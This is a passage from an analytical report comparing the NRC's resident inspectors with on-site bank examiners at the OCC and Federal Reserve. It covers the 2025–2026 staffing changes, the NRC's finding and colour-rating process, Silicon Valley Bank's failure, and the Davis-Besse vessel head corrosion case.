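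Those consequences may discourage examiners from giving a poor rating. OCC staff raised this problem with a team of foreign supervisors, whose review the OCC (2013) published. A downgrade from 2 to 3 on the agency's scale triggered automatic restrictions, and some examiners hesitated to downgrade a bank when they thought the restrictions were inappropriate. A bank on the borderline was known as a "dirty 2". According to a follow-up review that the OCC (2016) published, the agency kept the scale but clarified in its procedures that ratings must reflect the risk whatever the consequences.

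### What supervisors check, and what they take on trust

Supervisors mostly ask whether a bank can identify, measure and control its own risks. They seldom value its loans or trades themselves. If a trading desk reports a daily risk figure, for example, they are more likely to ask who checks the model, who sees the result and what happens when the desk exceeds its limit than to recalculate the figure.

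They have little choice, because the average New York Fed team, about 22 people including its risk specialists, could not recheck the positions of a global bank, and many of the positions would change before the team finished. The approach also keeps responsibility with the bank's managers, who might take less care if they expected examiners to catch their mistakes. The NRC made much the same argument about plant owners in the 1970s.

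In some important cases, supervisors do more than read the bank's conclusions, though most of the raw data still comes from the bank. Examiners test samples of transactions, more extensively in formal examinations than in routine monitoring. Since 1977 the three federal banking agencies have jointly reviewed large loans that several banks share, so that they classify each loan the same way at every bank. In 2014 analysts at the New York Fed worked through detailed data on firms' funding and on the exposures of the largest derivatives dealers. The yearly capital review added an independent judgement of a firm's strength.

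The New York Fed had already seen a weakness in concentrating on controls. In its 2011 reorganisation, it told teams to learn how each business made money and what risks its strategy involved. Teams were to treat risk management and internal audit less as ends in themselves, and ask whether they supported the firm's strategy and stated risk appetite. Supervisors who understand a business in this way can also notice when it earns far more than its reported risks would explain, which may mean the reports are wrong even if the bank has followed its control procedures.

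Most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, as Tarullo points out. Supervisors influence the bank through repeated discussion, often about practices that no rule covers. This takes judgement, but an agency's leaders cannot easily tell whether an examiner has judged a bank well, so they try to direct the work through standard procedures. Tarullo thinks these procedures can both discourage judgement and burden banks with unnecessary demands. If he is right, a team can complete its yearly cycle and still miss the bank's most important risk.

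### Inside the bank or outside it?

To judge a bank's controls, examiners also need some idea of what good controls look like elsewhere. This was the main concern of the supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore who reviewed the OCC in 2013 at the request of its head, Thomas Curry. Their leader had worked at the International Monetary Fund. The group advised the agency to move resident examiners into shared OCC offices where feasible, and to continue the resident programme only "on a much smaller scale".

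The reviewers accepted that working inside the bank gave examiners good access to its managers and information systems, but it also separated them from colleagues at other banks. Some examiners below the top posts had been at the same bank for many years. They might become stale or too familiar with its middle managers, and they might assume its controls were adequate because they had nothing to compare them with. If examiners worked from shared offices instead, specialists could work on several banks, and the OCC would look more independent. The bankers the reviewers interviewed liked the close contact with examiners but also wanted to hear more about how other banks handled the same risks.

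This advice was informed, but it was not based on measured results. The team worked at the OCC for little more than a week and did no in-depth analysis of any area. The three countries were chosen partly because their large banks had come through the financial crisis well, and nobody showed that the location of examiners' desks had contributed to that. The foreign agencies also differed from the OCC in other ways, such as keeping more of their risk specialists in central teams. At one agency, those specialists spent more than 30 per cent of their large-bank review time on comparisons.

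The OCC (2014) responded in May 2014 by promising to reduce the number of on-site examiners over time. It planned to expand its group of lead experts and risk specialists from 21 to 100, partly by moving people out of the resident teams. Examiners who stayed on site would keep unrestricted, real-time access to the bank's information systems and immediate contact with its managers. About 130 of the 580 examiners in large-bank supervision already worked in shared OCC offices then, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*.

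When a review team returned in November 2016, most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked on site. A larger proportion of the large-bank staff now worked in OCC offices, but mainly because the agency had built up its group of lead experts. The reviewers told the OCC to "redouble its efforts". To preserve access, they suggested that the agency keep secure rooms at the banks for visits and give examiners video links and secure connections to the banks' data.

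The OCC dropped the plan instead. On 6 December 2017, Joseph Otting, a former banker in his second week as Comptroller, announced that examiners could stay in the banks (Schroeder, 2017, *U.S. Comptroller Halts Plan to Remove In-House Bank Examiners*). He said moving them was impractical, and the agency cited the price of Manhattan office space and the time examiners would lose travelling to the banks. Otting also argued that other reforms, such as rotating examiners, already guarded against capture.

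By then the OCC had 517 examiners inside banks, up from 430 in 2015, according to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. They made up about 65 per cent of its large-bank examiners in both years, so the plan had barely taken effect when Otting ended it. His predecessor, the acting Comptroller Keith Noreika, had favoured a compromise in which examiners would leave the banks in cheaper cities such as Pittsburgh but stay in those in New York.

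Cost is a fair objection, but it is separate from the reviewers' concern about comparing banks. The 2016 team found that the lead experts had partly addressed that concern by improving the OCC's view across banks and contributing to the plans for individual ones. The agency had therefore gained some of the benefit of shared offices without moving most of its resident examiners.

The New York Fed, by contrast, decided to bring its teams back to its own offices permanently, so that they would share more information and keep more independence. The teams had long worked in separate, access-controlled areas inside the banks, but by 2014 they could reach the banks' systems from elsewhere. Staff on the teams for the largest firms spent about 55 per cent of their hours on site in 2014, compared with about 90 per cent over the previous ten years. In December 2017, however, American Banker quoted an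 unnamed person who said that only a few of the New York Fed's roughly 200 in-house examiners had moved. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though many examiners may have kept a desk at the bank while spending more of their time elsewhere.

Supervisors in Britain and the euro area work from their own offices rather than being permanently based inside the banks. In Britain, staff of the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, visit the firms. For each of the euro area's most significant banks, the European Central Bank forms a joint supervisory team from its own staff and those of national authorities. This team monitors the bank, and separate inspection teams go in for a limited time to examine particular subjects.

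These arrangements keep the dedicated team but not its permanent desk at the bank. They don't prove that supervision works better that way, but they show that a team can follow one bank all year without being based there. Examiners can receive the bank's risk reports remotely, though they miss chance conversations in the corridor. The case for a permanent desk is therefore weaker at a bank than at a nuclear plant, where an inspector has to be present to notice a leak that nobody has reported.

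### Staffing and organisation in 2026

The OCC did not return to the relocation plan under its next few leaders. Its *Bank Supervision and Examination* page describes "a continuous, on-site presence" at the largest banks it supervises. That description predates 1 October 2025, when the OCC split its single supervision group into three, for community banks, regional and midsize banks, and large and global institutions. The last group covers banks with more than $500 billion in assets and those with foreign parents, according to American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move*. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, said the new structure would fit supervision to each bank's risks and make better use of examiners.

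Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff in October 2025 that she expected to cut her division from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reported that most of the reduction would come from retirements, voluntary departures and posts left unfilled. The cut is much deeper than the 10 per cent the Federal Reserve planned for its whole workforce by 2027, as Banking Dive noted.

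The 30 per cent cut applies to Bowman's division in Washington, according to an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). The dedicated teams of examiners at the banks that Eisenbach and colleagues describe belonged to the New York Fed, whose supervision group alone had about 675 people at the end of 2014. In their account, Washington staff helped to set the teams' priorities, decide ratings and prepare formal enforcement. The cut therefore falls on people who direct and check the teams from outside, much as the NRC's cuts fall mainly on visiting specialists.

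Bowman presents the reorganisation as a way to make supervision more efficient. She has also argued that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on process and documentation. Tarullo's analysis gives this argument some support, since he too thinks standard procedures can crowd out judgement. He also notes that the supervisory failings at the banks that collapsed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, went back several years and occurred under agency leaders appointed by both parties. A larger staff would not necessarily have prevented those failings.

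But cutting staff does not improve judgement either, and Tarullo expects supervision to fail if leaders dramatically reduce its resources. In Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*, former regulators warned that the job losses could make the division less efficient. Voluntary departures are especially risky because managers have limited control over who leaves and may lose the most experienced people first.

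The division is also being reorganised. Bowman said in June 2026 that the Federal Reserve had settled on a new structure for it (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). In October the Federal Reserve announced that it would divide bank supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). It also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Fewer regions could make decisions more consistent, but staff will have to learn new reporting lines while their numbers fall.

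Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said the cuts would impair supervisors' ability to respond to risks quickly and forcefully, and that the Federal Reserve had needed nearly a decade to build up its capacity. If the cuts turn out to be a mistake, new recruits will need years to gain the experience the division has lost.

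## What happens after an inspector or examiner finds a problem?

Access to a plant or bank lets an inspector or examiner find problems. To get them fixed, the regulator needs the legal power to order a repair, restrict a business or shut it down, and the willingness to use that power in time. The NRC ties its response to a published scale, so a plant's owner can largely predict what a finding will lead to. Bank regulators also have strong powers, but they decide case by case, and mostly in private, how hard to press.

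### A neglected pump

The V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina has a turbine-driven pump that supplies cooling water in an emergency. In December 2025 the NRC reported that the owner, Dominion Energy, had not properly planned and carried out maintenance on the device that stops the pump's turbine if it spins too fast. Inspectors recorded the problem under their maintenance effectiveness procedure, one of the five procedures the agency has since merged into others.

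Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), an inspector who notices a problem first decides whether the plant's owner failed to meet a requirement or a standard it had adopted for itself, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause. If both are true, the owner's failure is a "performance deficiency". For example, if poor maintenance leads to a faulty pump, the deficiency is the poor maintenance. If a pump breaks down although the owner did everything properly, the NRC deals with it in other ways.

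The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a finding and receives a colour. If not, the owner must still correct it, but it does not count in the plant's assessment.

The NRC changed this test on 18 May 2026. Inspectors had worked from general questions and a list of examples, which left room for disagreement. King reported that the number of low-level findings had differed widely between the agency's regions, most of all in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but the staff expected the effect to fade as inspectors left. Under the new criteria, a deficiency is generally more than minor only if it had an actual impact, such as causing an unplanned shutdown. A deficiency that only might have made the plant less reliable in future is minor. A loss of safety margin is also minor if the equipment could still do its job.

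*NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives plant owners examples of how deficiencies are classified. A deficiency is minor if an emergency system remained usable without any help. If the system remained usable only because of repairs, temporary measures or a new analysis, the finding is Green, the lowest colour. The finding is also Green if one containment valve does not work but a second valve in the same line does.

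These criteria should make inspectors more consistent, but they may also leave early warnings out of the record. In November 2022, a routine test at V.C. Summer revealed faulty fuel piping on an emergency diesel generator. Newsday reported that cracks and leaks had been found at least five times over two decades. If the generator could still run after the earlier leaks, an inspector today might class each one as minor, and readers of the public reports would have trouble seeing the pattern.

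The NRC also counts findings to identify weaknesses that affect several parts of a plant. The threshold is 20 findings involving human performance, or 12 involving how the owner finds and fixes problems, in an assessment period. King acknowledged that fewer Green findings could affect this part of the assessment. Unless the agency lowers the thresholds, plants will reach them less often even if their performance stays the same.

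### Who chooses the colour

Inspectors can normally classify a deficiency as minor or Green themselves, with help from the region's risk analysts if needed. If the staff involved disagree, a review board must settle the matter and a director at headquarters must approve the result. A resident inspector can start the process that leads to a rating above Green but cannot impose one, because any deficiency that might rank that high goes to a Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, which includes representatives from headquarters.

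The colour depends mainly on how much the deficiency increased the risk of an accident. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets these bands for the added yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | More than 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
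| Yellow | More than 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

The NRC applies a second set of bands, ten times stricter, to the chance of a large early release of radioactive material. It uses other criteria for subjects such as security, where analysts cannot easily calculate a probability.

The same poor maintenance can be rated White or Green, depending on how long the equipment was out of action before someone noticed. Suppose a reactor's yearly chance of core damage is 3 in 100,000 higher while a certain pump is broken. If the pump is broken for two months, a sixth of a year, the added risk is about 5 in a million, which is White. If someone notices after a week, the added risk is about 0.6 in a million, which is Green.

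The owner can contest a rating above Green before it becomes final, either in writing or at a conference with the NRC. For example, the agency first proposed a Yellow rating for the V.C. Summer diesel generator, but lowered it to White after Dominion showed that the generator could still have run for six hours in an emergency.

Arguing over a rating also takes time, and the NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying a problem. It announced the generator's final rating on 28 December (NRC 2023), 13 months after the test that exposed the fault, although the official count can start later than the discovery. The pump's rating took less time. In its December 2025 report, the agency promised a decision within 90 days, and it made the White rating final early in 2026.

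To avoid long arguments about small problems, the NRC lets inspectors drop an issue when the rules are ambiguous and the issue could not rank above Green. They don't have to decide whether the owner broke a rule. Once the direct work of an inspection is over, managers must review open issues every week, and they must consider dropping an issue when headquarters staff have spent 16 hours on it. This leaves more time for serious problems, but the next inspector may face the same ambiguity.

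The NRC handles suspected deliberate violations separately, under its older enforcement system. The agency's investigators gather the facts, and its lawyers decide whether the violation was wilful. The same system covers false information and failures to report, because they interfere with the NRC's ability to oversee the plant.

When the NRC introduced the new test in May, it said it had changed only the line between minor and Green. In August, it also changed what puts a radiation safety finding above Green. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), a substantial potential for a worker to receive too much radiation no longer does so, and now shows only that the deficiency is more than minor.

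### From a colour to a shutdown

The NRC places each plant in one column of a table called the Action Matrix, based on inspection findings and the performance indicators that owners report. The table below condenses the version in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results Green, or White findings that the owner identified itself | Baseline inspection only |
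| 2 | Any other White result | Inspectors review the owner's analysis of the cause and its repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A broader inspection, including an independent check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One Red result or several Yellow | A wide-ranging inspection, an assessment of safety culture and written commitments from the owner; possible orders, including a shutdown |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

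The White finding on the pump put V.C. Summer in Column 2. The NRC counts the increased oversight as starting in the third quarter of 2025, before the rating was final. Inspectors then reviewed the owner's account of what went wrong and challenged parts of it. On 31 March 2026, the agency proposed a second White finding, for an inadequate maintenance strategy that left the same pump inoperable. Dominion Energy South Carolina's *Response to Apparent Violation* treats the second finding as a separate case.

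The second finding would not by itself move the plant to Column 3. Under the criteria revised in May 2026, a plant with several White results stays in Column 2, though its owner must look for common causes if the results concern the same area of safety. The new treatment of White findings that owners identify themselves rewards owners for looking for problems, but these findings no longer lead to a special inspection. Inspectors instead review the owner's analysis as part of their ordinary work.

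Regional managers who want to depart from the matrix in either direction need approval from the NRC's top staff official, who must tell the commissioners. The agency relies more on judgement in the worst cases. In Column 4, it must obtain written commitments from the owner, but it can choose whether to issue orders. It can also order a shutdown before the special inspection is complete.

Most of this happens in public, though the agency withholds some security information. A 2026 inspection report, for instance, describes a Green finding against an owner that had stored speed controllers for an emergency pump without filling them with oil, although the manufacturer recommended doing so. The agency also publishes each plant's column and assessment letters, and holds events where residents can question inspectors, so an owner that is slow to fix a problem must explain the delay to its neighbours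 as well as to the regulator.

### The bank examiner's ladder

A bank examiner who finds a weakness can take a similar series of steps, but no table prescribes when to take each one. Examiners normally send the bank a supervisory letter with their conclusions. The letter may contain a matter requiring attention, which is an instruction to correct a weakness within a reasonable time. The Federal Reserve has also used a more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention. The bank replies with a plan and a timetable, and examiners close the matter when they are satisfied that the correction works.

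If the bank does too little, the agency can lower its rating. According to Tarullo, the consequences can include higher deposit insurance premiums and a requirement to get approval for new directors or senior managers. A group that owns an investment bank must also keep its ordinary banks "well managed", which in practice means a rating of 1 or 2. Tarullo thinks banks may fix problems considerably faster while waiting for the agency to approve a merger.

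The next step may be a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement in which the bank promises specific improvements. A formal order is stronger, and the law generally requires the agency to publish it. Since 1966 regulators have been able to remove a bank's officials and order the bank to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 Congress added fines. Before 1966, they had few options between persuasion and drastic measures such as closing the bank or ending its deposit insurance. A bank could reasonably doubt that regulators would take such measures over a modest failing.

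Bank supervisors keep the early steps secret partly because publicity could cause the failure they want to prevent. If depositors learned that examiners doubted a bank's ability to repay them, they might withdraw their money at once. A nuclear reactor does not become more dangerous when its neighbours read an inspection report. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing which warnings a bank has ignored. Tarullo writes that the public usually sees supervision only after a bank fails.

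Discretion has a different cause, which is that Congress told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound but did not specify how safe. A bank that took no risk could not lend to households or businesses, so someone has to judge how much is too much. Capital rules answer only part of that question. Supervisors' guidance is not binding, so an examiner who wants a bank to change a lawful but risky practice must persuade it or convince more senior officials to use stronger powers.

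### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It had quadrupled in size in a few years. Ninety-four per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry. The bank had put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its customers were concentrated in one industry and began drawing down their deposits in 2022 as new investment fell.

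The bank's official figures looked sound because the capital rules it followed did not require it to count the fall in its bonds' value unless it sold them. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after, but regulators closed it before that could happen.

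Its supervisors had known about some of its weaknesses for well over a year. The Federal Reserve's own review, which Michael Barr led and published in April 2023, set out the sequence:

- In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity.
- In May 2022 they issued three more, on its board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022 they lowered its overall rating from 2 to 3 and began preparing a memorandum of understanding.
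- In November 2022 they issued a finding on how it modelled interest-rate risk.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had made the liquidity findings 16 months earlier. They had started work on the memorandum seven months before the failure but still had not issued it.

Supervisors had missed other chances to act. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to cover the outflows its own stress test projected over 30 days. It fell short, but supervisors took no action, possibly because they accepted management's argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than real. When the bank's models gave unfavourable results, it changed the assumptions instead of its business. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, yet supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. The bank also dropped its protection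 against rising interest rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

This was partly a failure to understand the danger. Tarullo found no sign in the published documents that supervisors recognised how much the bank could lose on its bonds, even after the Federal Reserve itself had begun raising rates sharply. Supervisors also failed to follow through on a problem they already knew about. The bank managed its liquidity poorly, and they had legal powers that they did not use.

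The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The review linked these failures to a change in policy after a 2018 law eased the rules for banks of this size. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

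Tarullo is less certain where the delay arose. The reports do not make clear whether the supervisors assigned to the bank were too patient or senior officials took too long to review their recommendations. He also warns that decisions that looked difficult but reasonable at the time can look foolish after a failure. That caution is fair for any single decision but less persuasive for 31 open findings, because supervisors had told the bank that each one needed correcting.

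He also sees a political reason for slow action. In good times few people want banks to lend less, so regulators who push for it have few allies. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property. Supervisors may hesitate to use even ample powers if they expect to be overruled or attacked for it.

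### The complaint about too much supervision

Banks often complain that examiners demand too much. They object in particular to findings about policies, committee procedures and documentation, which take up managers' time even when the bank's finances are sound. Some industry representatives go further and argue that supervisors use their discretion in ways that conflict with the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules and decisions. They say an agency that wants to bind every bank should propose a rule and let the public comment.

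Tarullo accepts that the complaints are sometimes justified. He thinks supervisors should not quietly raise requirements that a regulation has already set, or tell a bank how to design its governance when its results are satisfactory. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank also partly supports the industry's argument, because supervisors concentrated almost entirely on the bank's process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how vulnerable it was.

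However, the findings about process mattered because they showed that managers did not control the bank's risks. The bank failed before its managers had corrected the weaknesses. Supervisors needed to connect those findings to the bank's deposits and bonds, and then insist on changes. Writing fewer findings would help only if supervisors used the time saved to do that.

Regulators have largely sided with the banks since 2025. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would limit matters requiring attention mainly to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. In November, the Federal Reserve published principles for its supervisors that put material financial risks ahead of process, as Bowman had argued they should. It also relaxed its rating system so that a large banking group can count as well managed despite one deficient rating out of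 three, unless the deficiency is of the most serious kind. In 2026, Tarullo described the apparent policy of the agencies' new leaders as a "light touch approach".

Like the NRC's new threshold for findings, these changes make it harder to record a weakness before it has serious effects. The risk is greater at banks because outsiders cannot see the warnings and no table requires a response. If, as Barr's review suggests, supervisors were already slow because they felt they needed more evidence, requiring them to show material financial harm could make them slower.

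Regulators can also write firmer rules so that less depends on an examiner's persistence. In March 2026 the three banking agencies proposed that more banks count changes in the market value of some of their securities when calculating their capital. Those banks would then have to respond to losses on those securities even if their supervisors had failed to notice them.

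## What have permanent inspectors caught, and what have they missed?

The public knows much more about problems that permanent inspectors missed than about those they caught. A missed problem can lead to an accident, an investigation and a long report. When an inspector's question leads a plant to fix a valve, the only record may be a paragraph in a quarterly inspection report, and at a bank the equivalent record is confidential. Any collection of known cases will therefore make inspectors look worse than they are.

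### Problems that inspectors caught

In December 1998, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a small leak around the stem of a valve. They planned to deal with it without removing the valve's insulation. An NRC inspector questioned this because the leaking water contained boric acid, which had recently corroded three of the eight nuts holding another valve together. The workers removed the insulation and found a second leak, which extended three quarters of the way around the joint between the valve's body and its cover.

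The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) tells this story as a criticism of the agency itself. The inspection report had praised the plant's efforts to minimise the leak, and its summary did not mention that an inspector had needed to prompt the workers. NRC managers relied on such summaries when they assessed plants, so the problem the inspector caught did not count against the plant.

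NRC inspectors found that the owner of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa had not recognised that a cooling system was unusable, even after a signal that the system's turbine speed indicator was degraded. The NRC rated the problem White, according to NS Energy's *NRC issues second white finding to Duane Arnold nuclear power plant* (2014).

In 2026 an unnamed NRC employee told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems, but gave no examples (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency*). The claim is plausible, but it is hard to measure the inspectors' value from it, because the plants might have found some of these problems a week later, and others might have stayed hidden until an emergency.

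### Davis-Besse: a hole in the reactor vessel head

Davis-Besse also became the best-documented failure of the resident inspector system. The plant's reactor uses water containing boric acid to cool the fuel and help control the nuclear reaction. A steel lid more than 6 inches thick, called the vessel head, closes the top of the reactor vessel. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through it and house the mechanisms that move the control rods. If a nozzle cracks, water can escape onto the head, turn to steam and leave boric acid behind. Dry acid crystals do little damage, but in tests simulating a leaking nozzle, acid solutions ate away up to about 4 inches of steel a year. Such a leak could be too small for a plant's instruments to measure.

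In early March 2002, while the plant was shut down for refuelling, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. The surrounding steel should have held it in place. Next to the nozzle they found a cavity the size of a pineapple, which went all the way through the steel head to its stainless steel lining. Only that lining, less than a third of an inch thick, had been holding back the reactor's pressure, and its designers had never meant it to.

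The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). If it had broken, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, though it stressed how uncertain this was. GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

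The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC (2002) required the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to get the agency's approval before restarting it, and set up an oversight panel to follow the repairs. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement electricity. The NRC later proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then the largest in its history (ENR, *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator*). Most of the fine was for restarting the plant in 2000 without finding and stopping the leak.

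### What the residents knew

NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. The resident inspectors and their supervisor knew about most of the signs.

| Sign | Earlier condition | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8 from mid-1998; still 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
| Boric acid on the containment building's air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 |
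| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | Monthly replacement | Replacement as often as daily; reddish-brown deposits from May 1999 |
| Boric acid on the vessel head | Deposits found in 1996 | More deposits found in 1998 and 2000 |

FirstEnergy attributed these signs to a relief valve that leaked in 1998 and 1999 and to the joints above the vessel head, which had a long history of leaks. During a shutdown in 1999, workers repaired the valve, inspected the joints and found no leaks in them. The unexplained leakage afterward was still at least twice its old level. A laboratory identified the reddish-brown material on the filters as iron oxide and suggested that it came from a very small steam leak. The iron oxide meant that steel was corroding inside the containment building, but nobody knew which part.

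The residents described the leakage or its effects in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999. Their supervisor in the regional office discussed it with them and noted it in a daily logbook over about three years. The NRC did not press FirstEnergy harder because the plant's licence allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of unexplained leakage. Today the agency tells residents to pay particular attention once unexplained leakage exceeds a tenth of a gallon a minute, and Davis-Besse was above that level even after the 1999 repair.

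The best chance to find the damage came during the refuelling shutdown of April 2000. A plant worker reported, with photographs, about 15 gallons of red and brown deposits coming out of openings around the vessel head. In one place they were an inch and a half thick. The colour should have been a warning, since boric acid is white and turns red or brown when it has corroded steel.

A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of the two residents. That inspector told GAO he did not remember seeing them but had no reason to doubt the official. He said he would not have thought the deposits important at the time and would have assumed FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. The other resident said he had quite possibly read the report and would have reached the same conclusion.

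The former senior resident told the NRC's task force that he had known about boric acid on the head when the shutdown began. He remembered it as white crystals and did not think there was much of it. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor. The year before, after the valve nuts corroded, he had reviewed the plant's programme for controlling boric acid and had been satisfied with it.

FirstEnergy did not remove all the deposits, although its records indicated that it had, and nobody from the NRC checked the head after the cleaning. The task force found that the company's managers had long accepted damaged equipment and treated symptoms rather than causes to avoid interrupting production.

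### Why nobody put the signs together

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The NRC, FirstEnergy and the rest of the industry had failed to learn from earlier leaks, FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not combined the information it already had. By the April 2000 shutdown, the residents knew most, if not all, of the facts they needed to work out that the nozzles were leaking.

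None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or in the kind of cracking that affected the nozzles. A resident has to screen thousands of reported problems a year and cannot be an expert in all of them. The NRC's specialists might have recognised the danger, but the information didn't reach them. In 1993, the NRC and the industry had considered whether leaking nozzles could severely corrode a vessel head, and decided that plants would notice a leak in time.

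Short staffing made this worse. From November 1998 to October 1999, when the signs were becoming obvious, Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector. The NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the same region. The regional office was busy with three other plants in long shutdowns, and managers thought Davis-Besse was performing well and sent their inspectors elsewhere. The position of senior engineer supporting the residents was vacant during the 1998 and 2000 refuelling shutdowns.

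The shortage explains why the lone resident had little time to investigate in 1999. It explains less of what happened in April 2000, when the plant had two residents again and they had access to the photographs. More time would have helped only if someone had understood what the photographs showed.

Visiting inspectors missed the problem too. Specialists who examined parts of the vessel head during the 1998 and 2000 shutdowns did not later recall noticing anything unusual. In February 2001, a team checked how well the plant found and fixed its problems, the type of inspection that Commissioner Crowell defended in 2026. The team saw a one-line description of the April 2000 report and did not choose the report for closer review. The description mentioned leaking boric acid but not its colour or quantity. The residents' supervisor had not suggested reviewing the report because he did not think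 the leakage was significant enough.

Davis-Besse therefore only partly supports Crowell's case for visits by outsiders. An outside team has only a few days and thousands of records to choose from, so it depends on the residents to point out what is odd. At Davis-Besse, the residents lacked the expertise to interpret the facts they had, and the specialists saw too few of those facts.

### The decision to let the plant keep running

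In 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles. The NRC asked the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, in the spring of 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but in November 2001 they agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

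The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, criticised this decision in December 2002. He found that the NRC had made it "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought the staff had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

The commissioners rejected almost all of this. Their chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for them that the agency's experts had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in the short delay (Meserve 2003, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*). The cracks later found were within the range the experts had predicted. Nobody involved had known about the corrosion, so Meserve thought it unfair to judge the decision by it. He accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's precautions better.

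Meserve's defence is reasonable about the cracks. But the officials who made the decision lacked information about the corrosion partly because their own inspectors had not passed it on. In a second report, in October 2003, the inspector general found that the residents had reviewed the April 2000 report's description of the corrosion but had not recognised its importance or told regional managers about it, so headquarters did not consider it in November 2001.

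He also found that the regional managers had received many accounts of the leakage from the residents but had not ordered any inspection during the 2000 shutdown to check whether FirstEnergy had found the source. The NRC accepted that it needed to improve. One of its senior officials, Collins (2004), wrote in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* that the damage at Davis-Besse "represented an institutional failure on the part of the NRC".

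GAO also criticised the decision to let the plant run. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, and did not explain its reasoning in writing for more than a year. GAO's consultants thought the NRC had underestimated the risk of an accident, and even the NRC's own estimate was higher than it would normally accept. FirstEnergy contributed to the decision by giving the NRC an incomplete account of past inspections, which did not match the company's own videotapes showing heavy deposits still on the head.

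### What changed afterwards

The NRC trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and required more thorough examinations of vessel heads. It also told residents to review equipment trends twice a year and to follow up several of the plant's own problem reports in depth. These changes addressed the failure to connect small signs. Residents still had difficulty getting expert help. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, described by Lochbaum, only 52 per cent of residents felt they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions.

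The NRC missed hidden corrosion again at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In July 2020, plant staff discovered a leak in a pipe that supplies cooling water to a steam generator. Water trapped under the insulation had corroded the pipe. The system could still do its job, but the inspector general opened an inquiry into the NRC's oversight. The agency responded in its *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry*.

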